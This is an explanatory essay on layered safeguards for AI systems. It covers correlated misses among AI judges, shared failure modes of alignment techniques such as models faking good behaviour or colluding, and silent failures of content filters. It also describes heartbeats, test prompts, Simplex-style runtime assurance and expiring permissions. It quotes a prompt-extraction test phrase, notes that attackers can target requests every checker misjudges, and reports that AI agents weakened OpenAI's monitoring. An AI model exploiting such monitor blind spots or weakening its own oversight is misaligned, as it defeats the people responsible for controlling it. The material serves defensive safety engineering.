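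If a judge model makes the same mistake as the model it is checking, it will mark the false answer as correct. A safety monitor might similarly approve a harmful action because it also misclassifies the action as harmless. Goel and colleagues didn't test this in safety monitors, and their results are correlations on academic questions. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, across 130 models from the same period. If that trend has continued, individual monitors are improving but each adds less to the others.

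### Guardrails measured together

Yang's study of agent actions, described earlier, provides more direct evidence with newer models. Its judges were three Claude models and GPT-5.5. Yang converts the rate at which layers miss the same action into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

Two of the Claude judges had miss rates of 10.5% each and 5.2% together, which makes the pair equivalent to ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 independent layers. When Yang counted sending an action to a human as a miss, every pair of judges was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65. A layer of fixed rules plus one judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

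Using a judge from another company made little difference. Pairs that included a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude models.

Yang also tested whether a layer's accuracy alone predicts how much it adds. For each of the four possible teams of three judges, Yang counted how many of the team's misses one more layer would catch. Across the four teams, the fourth judge caught 22 and the rules caught 86, although both were about equally accurate on their own. (Counting a referral to a human as a catch narrows the gap, to 21 versus 31.) Adding rules for cloud systems then reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any team of three judges had missed. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have recorded a clear improvement, even though the combined system was no safer.

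It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from the kind of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee described. Yang estimates 32% to 62%, depending on how the calculation measures difficulty and counts referrals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* also attributes much of the joint failure in a different set of safeguards to the difficulty of the requests. The rest might come from similar training data or shared habits of judgement, but neither study can establish that.

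### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

The same concern applies to the methods developers use to make the main model safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

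They then compared seven techniques with seven *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: RLHF, in which people rate the model's answers; RLAIF, in which another AI rates them using written principles; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In a fourth, debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. A fifth, representation engineering, finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.

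| Condition | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or loss of performance | Not vulnerable | Unclear | Not vulnerable |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
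| AI systems collude with each other | Vulnerable, except RLHF | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

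The remaining two techniques differ more from current practice. Scientist AI would explain and predict but not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger model on the combined results. Dung and Mai think that these two techniques have the fewest failure modes, but that companies may not accept their cost.

They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, especially the three that are easiest to adopt. They suggest combining debate with representation engineering, if developers can make the two work together. These two clearly share only the last condition in the table.

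Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. They chose the techniques and conditions themselves, judged each combination by argument, and assigned no probabilities, so their table can't show how strongly the failures correlate. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider different enough to be promising additional layers. Their results therefore don't show that a guardrail would fail under the same conditions as the training of the model it guards.

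Safeguards that share a weakness also don't always fail at the same time. Four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which isn't reliable when a computer rounds numbers. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Early deception by a model might defeat RLHF and representation engineering together, or only one of them, and Dung and Mai's method can't distinguish these cases.

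### What imperfect diversity is worth

Even so, a second layer usually reduces risk, because a layer that can also block requests helps unless it misses everything the first one misses. In the example with easy and hard requests, a second checker cuts the miss rate from 5.9% to 2.5%, and in Yang's tests a second Claude judge roughly halved it.

Knight and Leveson's data also support the reply. They calculated how well every possible group of three programs would have done by majority vote. Littlewood and colleagues report that the groups were, on average, about ten times as reliable as the single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee that a particular group is reliable. In another experiment, with software built to commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the first one's failures. Littlewood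 and colleagues didn't have enough data to determine whether spending the same effort on one version would have achieved more.

The strongest argument against relying on imperfect diversity is that it may lead people to take greater risks. An operator who multiplies the two miss rates in the worked example would expect about 35 of every 10,000 harmful requests to get past both checkers, but about 251 actually do. If the operator releases a more dangerous model because of the lower figure, the public could be worse off than with a single checker and a more cautious release. Dung and Mai similarly argue that developers should proceed more cautiously if the failures of alignment techniques are highly correlated.

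The average is also less useful when attackers choose which requests to send. The figure of 251 assumes that only one harmful request in ten is hard to recognise. An attacker who learns which requests are hard can send only those, and 2,500 of every 10,000 would then get past both checkers. Adding more checkers would still help in this example, because each one catches half of the hard requests that reach it. But it wouldn't help with requests that every available checker misjudges. If 1% of harmful requests are like that, adding more of these checkers can't bring the miss rate below 1%, and an attacker who finds one such request can use it repeatedly.

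## How a safeguard's failure goes unnoticed

A *silent failure* is a failure that triggers no alarm and leaves the system looking normal. Users seldom report that a classifier has stopped working, and those who notice may be the ones trying to evade it.

Safeguards are prone to silent failure because a working one does nothing visible most of the time. On a day with no harmful prompts, a working filter and a dead one both block nothing. How suspicious that should make an operator depends on how often the filter usually blocks something. If blocks come at random at an average rate *b*, then

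chance of no blocks during a time *t* = e^(−*bt*)

A working filter that blocks 200 prompts an hour would practically never go ten minutes without a block, so ten minutes without one reveals a fault. A filter for weapons requests that blocks two prompts a day on average will block nothing on about 14% of days, even when it is working. The chance that a working filter would block nothing falls to 1% only after 2.3 days. Failures are therefore hardest to notice in the safeguards against the rarest harms, which are often the worst.

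A silent failure can also defeat a policy of failing closed, under which a product blocks any request that has no safety verdict. The policy works only if the product detects that the verdict is missing. If a broken classifier returns "safe" for everything, requests go through whether the product fails open or closed. The same problem occurs when a rule drops out of a model's context.

### How long a hidden fault lasts

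If only a test can reveal a fault, the exposure depends on how often somebody tests. Let λ be the rate at which the safeguard fails and τ the time between tests. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λτ, as long as that number is small. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the safeguard is dead for half of it, τ/2. The average dead time per interval is λτ × τ/2, and dividing by the length of the interval gives

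average share of time dead = λτ/2

A safeguard that fails once per 1,000 hours has a failure rate λ of 0.001 per hour. With daily tests, it is down 0.001 × 24/2 = 1.2% of the time, or about 105 hours a year. Hourly tests cut this to 0.05%, or a little over four hours a year.

The formula assumes that repair is instant. If repairs take *R* hours and the product keeps running unscreened during them, the safeguard is down for a further λ*R* of the time. A four-hour repair adds 0.4 percentage points, eight times the exposure that remains with hourly tests. An operator who already tests hourly would therefore gain little from testing more often, and much more from blocking requests as soon as a test fails.

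The formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Suppose an hourly test finds 90% of them, and the rest last until a monthly review. The safeguard is then down about 3.6% of the time, over 70 times as much as with a perfect hourly test. Running the same test every minute would hardly help, because nearly all the downtime comes from faults that the test can't detect.

### FirstEnergy's alarms on 14 August 2003

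An unnoticed software failure contributed to the blackout across parts of the northeastern United States and Canada on 14 August 2003. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on software that alerted its control room when a power line shut down or a measurement passed its limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up. Engineers needed weeks to find the fault. The Register (2004) reports that two processes had written to the same data structure at once, which sent the program into an infinite loop.

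A system can be set up to warn operators when its alarms fail, but FirstEnergy's wasn't. At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and a standby server took over automatically. The program was still stalled when it moved to the standby, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. At 15:08 they finished restarting the main server. Its diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

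The rest of the system generally continued to collect accurate data. The operators could have checked the grid screen by screen, but they didn't realise they needed to. Some of what they saw was also out of date. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the paper charts on the wall kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

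At 14:32, AEP, a neighbouring company, called about a brief fault on a high-voltage line. The FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report, which didn't match the information from FirstEnergy's own tools. Between 15:05 and 15:41, that line and two others touched overgrown trees and shut down, and no alarm sounded. An operator told the IT staff about the alarm problem at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm. They discussed restarting the whole system but decided against it, partly because it would have left them with even less information while the grid was precarious. The uncontrolled cascade began about 24 minutes later.

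MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across the region, had also lost a safeguard. Its software normally updated a model of the grid every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic updates to fix a problem, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but further problems kept the model from working properly until 16:04.

It is debatable how much the alarm failure contributed to the blackout. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the industry's reliability organisation, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees, which supports that view. But the grid's condition required the operators to act once the first line was lost at 15:05, about an hour before the cascade. With working alarms, they would have known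 they needed to act, although they might still have failed to do so in time.

### The same pattern in AI services

AI services can also lose a safeguard without an obvious sign. When its content filter fails, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI returns the unfiltered answer with a success code, and Google's platform continues without its Model Armor filter if that filter is unreachable. Developers have to turn on logging to see Model Armor's results, and Google Cloud's *Configure logging* shows separate settings for Gemini models and for the servers that connect agents to tools. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool maker Promptfoo, warns that an ordinary answer with no sign of a block doesn't prove that screening ran.

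A filter can run without blocking anything. According to Google Cloud, the command that applies a project's minimum Model Armor settings to Gemini selects "inspect only" by default. A developer who expects the filter to block gets no protection from it until someone changes that setting. The developer can't discover this from traffic that contains nothing to block.

On 27 October 2026, detection itself failed in Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps, which screens prompts on their way to customers' AI applications. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* lists 14 categories that the product looks for, including violent crimes, weapons and self-harm. At 16:31 UTC, Cloudflare announced in *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) that it was investigating "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later it marked the problem as identified and wrote that it was still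 working on a fix. The two updates don't give a cause, an end time or the number of affected prompts.

Customers may have had trouble finding those prompts themselves. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists eight results the product can attach to a request, and none of them means "the check did not run". The main result for unsafe topics is "yes" if the list of detected categories contains anything and "no" if it is empty, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.unsafe_topic_detected*. If a failed check leaves that list empty, the prompt gets the same "no" as a harmless one, and a rule that blocks unsafe prompts lets it through. Neither page specifies what a failed check returns, so the October failures may have returned something different.

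A better design reports separately whether a check ran and what it found. Model Armor does this when developers call it directly instead of through Google's platform, and Promptfoo advises developers to treat a partial or failed check as undetermined instead of clean. An application can then block content that wasn't fully checked if it needs to.

Cloudflare had a similar problem on 26 May 2026, when for 21 minutes it didn't correctly scan certain prompts for confidential data, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026). Both cases are public because Cloudflare noticed them. An operator who estimates λ from status pages will probably get too low a figure, because those pages leave out faults that nobody has found.

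### Four ways to detect a dead safeguard

The main methods of detection find different faults:

| Fault | Heartbeat | Known-bad test prompts | Counting checks against requests | Signed proof with every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has crashed | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| It is running but stalled | Usually misses | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| It returns "safe" for everything | Misses | Detects | Misses | Usually misses |
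| One request in 20 skips it | Misses | Detects slowly | Detects | Detects |
| A new feature sends prompts around it | Misses | Misses, unless the tests use that feature | Detects | Detects |
| It misses a new kind of attack | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

A *heartbeat* is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the signal stops, an alarm goes off, so operators don't mistake a crashed program for one with nothing to report. But a basic heartbeat would have missed the fault at FirstEnergy, where diagnostics showed every process running while the alarms were frozen. A heartbeat is more useful if the program sends it only after completing a check.

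Operators can test a filter's output directly by sending it prompts that it should flag. Promptfoo's examples include a request to ignore all instructions and reveal the system prompt, which the filter should flag, and a question about the capital of France, which it shouldn't. The harmless question is necessary because a filter that blocks everything would pass the first test. The test also has to look for the filter's own signal, because the model may be trained to refuse the bad prompt even when the filter is down. A filter set to "inspect only" can still pass, because it flags prompts without blocking them.

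Periodic tests can miss an intermittent fault for a while. If a filter skips a share *f* of requests at random, the chance that at least one of *n* tests reveals the fault is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 5%, it takes 59 tests to reach a 95% chance, or about an hour at one test a minute.

Tests also miss failures that affect only inputs they don't include. During its November 2025 outage, Cloudflare kept filtering email, but some of its checks for newly registered domains didn't trigger. A test message aimed at a different check would have produced the expected result. Google's integration doesn't support screening prompts with file uploads such as PDFs, so a successful test with typed text doesn't show that prompts with uploads are screened. If the product stores verdicts for prompts it has seen before, a repeated test prompt may get the right verdict from storage while the classifier is down,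 so testers should vary the wording.

Comparing the number of completed checks with the number expected can reveal skipped checks. Suppose an assistant answers 100,000 requests in a day and its guardrail should check every prompt and every answer, which makes 200,000 checks. If the guardrail completed only 199,000, then 1,000 are missing, whether they were all in one region or scattered across the day. The counts of requests and checks should come from different systems, such as the model provider's bill and the guardrail's log, because a fault in a shared log could remove a request and its checks together. Counting checks can't detect wrong verdicts, but if the filter normally blocks many prompts, a sudden fall in the number of blocks may reveal them.

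Signed proof can show that a guardrail ran, even to users who don't trust the operator. For *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues ran an agent and its guardrail in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a computer that records a fingerprint of the program loaded into it. The environment signs a document that links the fingerprint to the user's prompt and the agent's answer. Anyone with the guardrail's published code can then verify that this exact code ran. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the answer in 100, and verification caught every change. Guardrail checks and answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server.

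If users' software rejects any answer without a valid proof, users will notice immediately if the guardrail is skipped. But the proof doesn't show that the guardrail's verdict was right. Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in one test, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could study the published code and craft answers that get past the guardrail. The proof covers the program that calls the classifier, but in these experiments the classifier itself ran on an outside service. If the program let answers through whenever that service failed, those answers would still carry a valid proof, though a careful reader of the code could find the flaw in advance.

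### When the monitor fails too

All four methods add a component that can also fail silently. A test program may crash, or a count may stop updating while the dashboard still shows the last healthy figure, like the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts. A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a third to check it because it could also fail silently.

Any check on a safeguard can also fail unnoticed, but this does less harm than it seems to if the failures are independent. Suppose a program tests the safeguard every hour, a person checks both once a day, and the safeguard and the program each fail once per 1,000 hours on average. If the program never failed, the safeguard would be down 0.05% of the time. The program's failures raise this to only about 0.06%, because they matter only when the safeguard then fails before the person's next check.

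This result changes when the safeguard and its test program can fail from the same cause. If one safeguard failure in ten also disables the test program, those failures last until the daily check, and the safeguard is down about 0.17% of the time. Running the test program on separate servers, with a separate login and a separate way to alert staff, is therefore more useful than adding a third monitor beside the first two. The program should also be out of reach of the agents that the safeguard restrains, because not every safeguard failure is an accident. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

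An operator can also end the regress by making the test program's failure visible. Each successful test could let the product run for another ten minutes. If the test program died, the product would soon stop and its users would complain. Any fault that prevented a successful test would also cause downtime, so this method suits only safeguards whose loss is worse than a stoppage. It also doesn't help if the test program reports success without testing anything. To find that fault, the operator has to periodically switch off the safeguard in a copy of the product and check that the test fails.

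Somebody also has to act on the alarm. FirstEnergy's automatic pages worked on 14 August, but they went to staff responsible for the computers, not the grid. An alarm about a classifier that has stopped working should go to someone with the authority to stop the product. The engineers who restart the classifier should test it with a prompt it should flag before they report it fixed.

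## Which kinds of redundancy help

When an alarm reports that a safeguard has stopped working, something else has to protect the system until engineers repair the safeguard. *Redundancy* means having more than one component that can perform the same function. If the components also differ in design, supplier or method, the redundancy has *diversity*. An operator can also do without a backup and design the system to stop safely.

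### Seven options and five failures

Suppose a product relies on one AI classifier that runs on a supplier's servers. The table shows whether each addition would still protect the product if that classifier failed in one of five ways. The entries are judgements based on the incidents and measurements described earlier, not results from a single experiment.

| Addition | One machine fails | A region or supplier fails | Bad update | Shared misjudgement | Surge in demand |
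|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Second region | Yes | Region only | If updates are staggered | No | Partly |
| Second supplier | Yes | Yes, unless both use one cloud | Usually | A little | If it has spare capacity |
| Check of a different kind | If it runs separately | If it runs separately | Usually | Partly | Usually |
| Local check beside the model | Yes | Yes | Usually | Depends on the check | Yes |
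| Safety trained into the model | Yes | Yes | Unless the update replaces the model | A little | Yes |
| Safe fallback state | If the product notices | If it can get there alone | If the product notices | No | Yes, but users lose service |

A second copy is the cheapest protection against the failure of a single machine, but it has to start from a clean state. FirstEnergy's standby server instead took over an alarm program that had already stalled. A different kind of check, such as a set of fixed rules, helps only if it runs on other hardware. Local checks and trained refusals run on the model's own servers, so the classifier's breakdown doesn't affect them.

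**When a region or supplier fails**, a copy in the same region fails too. A copy in another region avoids this, but every region may depend on the supplier's one login service. A second supplier protects against both failures unless both suppliers rent the same cloud. Local checks and trained refusals don't need the supplier, so they work like the self-sufficient nodes that prevented sudden collapse in the physicists' network models. But neither carries over if traffic moves to another company's model. A product can use a fallback state only if it can reach that state without contacting the failed region.

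Identical copies don't protect against **a bad update**, because they all receive it. Running in several regions helps if the supplier updates one region at a time and waits between them. The delay has to apply to settings and data as well as code, which it didn't in Google's June 2025 outage. Another supplier's classifier, a rule engine and a local check usually have their own software, but one bad settings file from the operator could still reach them all. A fallback state doesn't help if the update makes the classifier return "safe" for everything.

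A copy of the model in another region doesn't protect against misjudgement, because it has the same weights and makes the same mistakes. A second supplier's model adds little, since AI judges from different companies overlapped about as much as judges from one company in Yang's tests. Fixed rules added much more. A local probe that reads the model's activations might catch requests that a text classifier misses, but a smaller version of the same classifier probably wouldn't. Trained refusal adds little because it tends to catch the same requests as the classifier. A shared misjudgement doesn't trigger the fallback state, because nothing signals a fault.

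In a surge, extra copies and regions add capacity, but retries can use it up. A second supplier helps only if it can take the whole load. Fixed rules need very little compute, a local check's capacity grows with the number of model servers, and trained refusal needs no extra request. Switching to a fallback state reduces the load, but stopping many systems at once can create new problems, as it did with Waymo's cars.

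Fixed rules that run alongside the model combine two rows of the table and give at least partial protection in every column. They also need few resources, so they are a sensible first addition. But they stop only what somebody thought to write a rule against.

### The Simplex architecture

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller runs the system as long as the simple one could still take over safely. According to Foo's slides on Sha's paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the paper's main conclusion is that reliability depends on a simple, reliable core, not on the degree of diversity.

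Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses sorting a list as an example. Engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved works and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A simple test then checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The list always comes out correctly sorted, and this would be true even if a person replaced the fast program.

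That works because checking a sorted list is easy. An aircraft's computer often can't determine whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the aircraft would still be in a condition that the simple controller could handle. If it might not be, the system rejects the command. Otherwise the system accepts the complex controller's command without confirming that it is correct. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup controller uses control laws from the older 747. The newer controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can manage. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for architectures that check an untrusted component while it runs and switch to a trusted one when necessary.

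Suppose an AI agent updates the software on a company's 100 servers, and the company needs 70 of them to serve its customers. The simple controller is a script that halts the updates and restores the old version. A small program approves an update only if at least 70 untouched, healthy servers would remain, so the agent can work on up to 30 servers at a time. If five other servers break down, the limit falls to 25. The program doesn't need to judge whether the update is good, because the untouched servers can still serve the customers if it is bad.

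Sha lists three conditions engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, so the agent must not have permission to edit the script. The simple part must run in time, and it must work despite the faults the engineers expect. An update that damages a database shared by all 100 servers would defeat this design, because the rule is based only on the number of servers.

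The rules can also loosen over time. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents describe the sandboxes and lists of permitted commands that restrain AI companies' agents, but don't specify who writes the policies behind them. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so they could approve a long series of small exceptions without noticing how much they had weakened the protection.

Simplex does much less for a chatbot. The simple controller is easy to build, since it only has to refuse. But deciding when to refuse takes another AI model, because no short rule can tell a chemistry lesson from help with a weapon, and that model is the kind of unverified component Simplex was meant to contain. An agent that writes email has the same problem. A program can limit it to approved recipients, but can't verify that a message is honest or that it won't embarrass the company, and nobody can unsend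 the message.

### When two failure probabilities can be multiplied

Two ordinary safeguards tend to miss the same requests, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that multiplication can be valid if one safeguard is so simple that it may be perfect.

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, for example, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claimed that it was free of faults. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler, so it is reasonable to ask how likely it is to contain *any* design fault that could ever stop it from working when needed.

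Call the complex channel A and the simple channel B. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that A fails on a given request, and *p*ᵦ the probability that B is imperfect. If B is perfect, the pair can't fail. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does. The pair then fails only if A fails *and* B is imperfect:

probability that both fail ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

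The multiplication is valid because B's imperfection is a property of the whole program. A difficult request may make A fail, but it doesn't change whether B contains a fault.

For an AI agent that pays invoices, A could be an AI judge that misses 1% of payments to unapproved accounts, and B could be a short program that checks the account number against a list. Engineers might put the chance of a relevant fault in B at 5%. If the agent attempts 10,000 forbidden payments, the expected number that get through is at most five. That average combines a 95% chance that none get through with a 5% chance that as many as 100 do, and an operator with a single copy of B won't know which case applies.

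The result doesn't extend to a pair of AI classifiers. Testers know that an AI classifier misses some requests, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is just *p*ₐ. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and that engineers then have to replace the channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the work to a "quasi-perfect" channel in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, but a classifier that misses one harmful request in 20 is far from quasi-perfect.

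The channels can also share a fault, the problem that β measures for identical copies. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the probability of such a fault:

probability that both fail ≤ *C* + *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value of *C* for a very carefully analysed system. Most AI products are analysed far less carefully. If there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with the list of approved accounts, and both the judge and the program rely on it, the bound rises from 0.0005 to 0.0105. Protecting the list would then help far more than improving either check.

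B also catches only violations of the rule it enforces. If the agent tries to pay a fraudulent invoice from an approved supplier, the program will let the payment through, and only the judge can stop it.

Choosing what the simple check should look at is hard. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless *both* fuel computers had failed, so this independent check was suppressed because the main system seemed to be working.

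Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check the condition that matters for safety, such as how fuel is distributed, rather than whether each component meets its specification. For an agent with access to customer records, the monitor would check whether records are leaving the company, not whether the agent used an approved tool. If engineers can state the condition precisely enough, existing software can generate a monitor that is guaranteed to match what they wrote.

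### Permission that expires

An agent usually keeps its permissions until somebody takes them away, so if the overseer crashes, the agent carries on. *Expiring permission* gives the agent authority for only a short time, after which it needs fresh approval. If the overseer crashes, the agent soon loses its authority. A train's dead man's handle works the same way, stopping the train if the driver lets go.

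In an AI system, an overseer (a person, a classifier or a monitoring program) issues a signed approval with an expiry time. Every tool the agent uses checks the approval before acting. The tools must do this themselves, using their own clocks, because an agent that enforced its own limit could ignore it.

Suppose each approval lasts 60 seconds and the overseer renews it every 20. If the overseer crashes, the agent can act for another 40 to 60 seconds:

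average time without oversight = duration − renewal interval / 2 = 60 − 10 = 50 seconds

An overseer that crashes once per 1,000 hours would leave the agent unsupervised for about seven minutes a year, compared with more than four hours with an hourly test and instant repair.

A shorter duration means more unnecessary stops. In this example the agent stops if three renewals in a row go missing. If the network loses 1% of them at random, that happens about once every 230 days. A company with 1,000 agents would have about four such stops a day, which is tolerable if the agents can resume their work. A network fault lasting a minute would stop all 1,000 together, and they would then all ask for approval at once. The company can spread out these requests by having each agent wait a random time before asking.

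Expiring permission protects against an overseer that goes offline, but not against one that gives wrong answers. A broken classifier that returns "safe" for everything will keep renewing the agent's permission. An agent can also delete a database in much less than 60 seconds, so irreversible actions need their own approval, valid for that action only. Approval also has to cover whatever the agent starts. If the agent schedules a job for midnight and its permission expires at six, the job will still run unless the scheduler checks the permission again at midnight.

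### Choosing a safe fallback state

Both Simplex and expiring permission can stop an agent at an awkward moment. They are safe only if the agent can, without its safeguard, reach and stay in a state where it can do little harm.

Some systems already have a safe state to fall back to. A research agent, for example, can stop writing and keep reading. Other tasks need redesigning. If the agent moving a hospital's records to a new system deletes each record from the old one after copying it, there is no good moment to stop, because doctors would have to search two incomplete sets. The hospital could instead keep using the old system while the agent builds a full copy, check the copy, and then switch over in a single step. The agent could then stop at almost any time without doctors noticing. Changes made to the old records in the meantime would have to be added to the copy before the switch,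 which makes the project slower and more expensive.

A fallback state may also be safe only for a while. If the hospital is moving its records because the old system is failing, an hour's pause is harmless but a month's may not be. Designers need to know how long the state stays safe, who takes over after that, and what happens if every copy of the system enters it at once. One starting point is the set of templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, which divide a safety monitor into guards on the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and treat the recovery action as a separate part of the design.

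### The cost of extra false blocks

A second check that can block requests will also block some harmless ones. If two checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they block

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

On 100,000 harmless requests, that is about 990 more false blocks than with one check.

The invented figures from earlier let us compare this with the harm prevented. One request in 10,000 is harmful and the model refuses 90% of those, so it would answer one harmful request per 100,000 requests. A single checker misses 5.9% of these, and a pair with the same blind spots misses 2.5%. For every 100,000 requests, the second checker therefore prevents about 0.034 harmful outputs and adds 990 false blocks, or about 29,000 false blocks for each harmful output prevented. As with failing closed, whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the output would be.

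The operator could instead block a request only when both checkers flag it. False blocks would almost disappear, but the miss rate would rise to 9.3%, higher than with one checker, because a request gets through if either checker misses it.

False alarms can be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a threshold that was wrong in an emergency, when the displays mattered most. A guardrail on a security agent could fail in a similar way, because containing a real break-in involves drastic commands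 that would look suspicious on a normal day.

### Sagan's argument and the replies

Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that additional protection can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways.

An extra component can itself cause a disaster. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains this with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Another engine makes it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of a fatal fire, and that the aircraft can fly on one. The risk of losing the aircraft is about 1% with one engine, 0.03% with two or three, and 0.04% with four. Similarly, an extra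 guard might help the attackers, and an extra AI safeguard might be a monitoring service that can read every customer's prompts, which gives an intruder another way in.

People also make less effort when they know that others are checking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it still crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down (Norman, 2004, *With safety and security, more can be less*). Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem. Software doesn't have this problem, but a person who approves an agent's actions may review them less carefully if a classifier is also checking them.

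Finally, people take more risks when they feel protected. If a machine has a backup limit switch, Norman writes, its operators become willing to run past the main one. An AI company that overestimates its second checker could make the same mistake. Norman also writes that dedicated workers disable whatever stops them from getting their work done. The Claude Code users who turned off permission prompts may be an example.

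Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects exist but objects that nobody has data on how strong they are. Sagan's illustration of shirking starts with a guard who is 75% effective and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each one added. Bunn shows what happens if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% *of its current value*. If one successful guard is enough, the chance of stopping an attack is:

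| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

So the conclusion that more guards are worse depends almost entirely on the choice of arithmetic. Bunn finds the collapse to zero implausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces. More guards can also make each one more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. With a larger force, a facility can also require two people to be present for critical tasks, which makes an insider less dangerous.

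Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three effects. Because of the insider threat, adding guards reduced security, since the ability to supervise them stayed fixed. Shirking led to wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Risk-taking didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system with little margin if an insider appeared. The simulation uses assumed values, so it shows how the effects could interact but not how large they are. Ghaffarzadegan also summarises other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought the dangers were overstated, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job.

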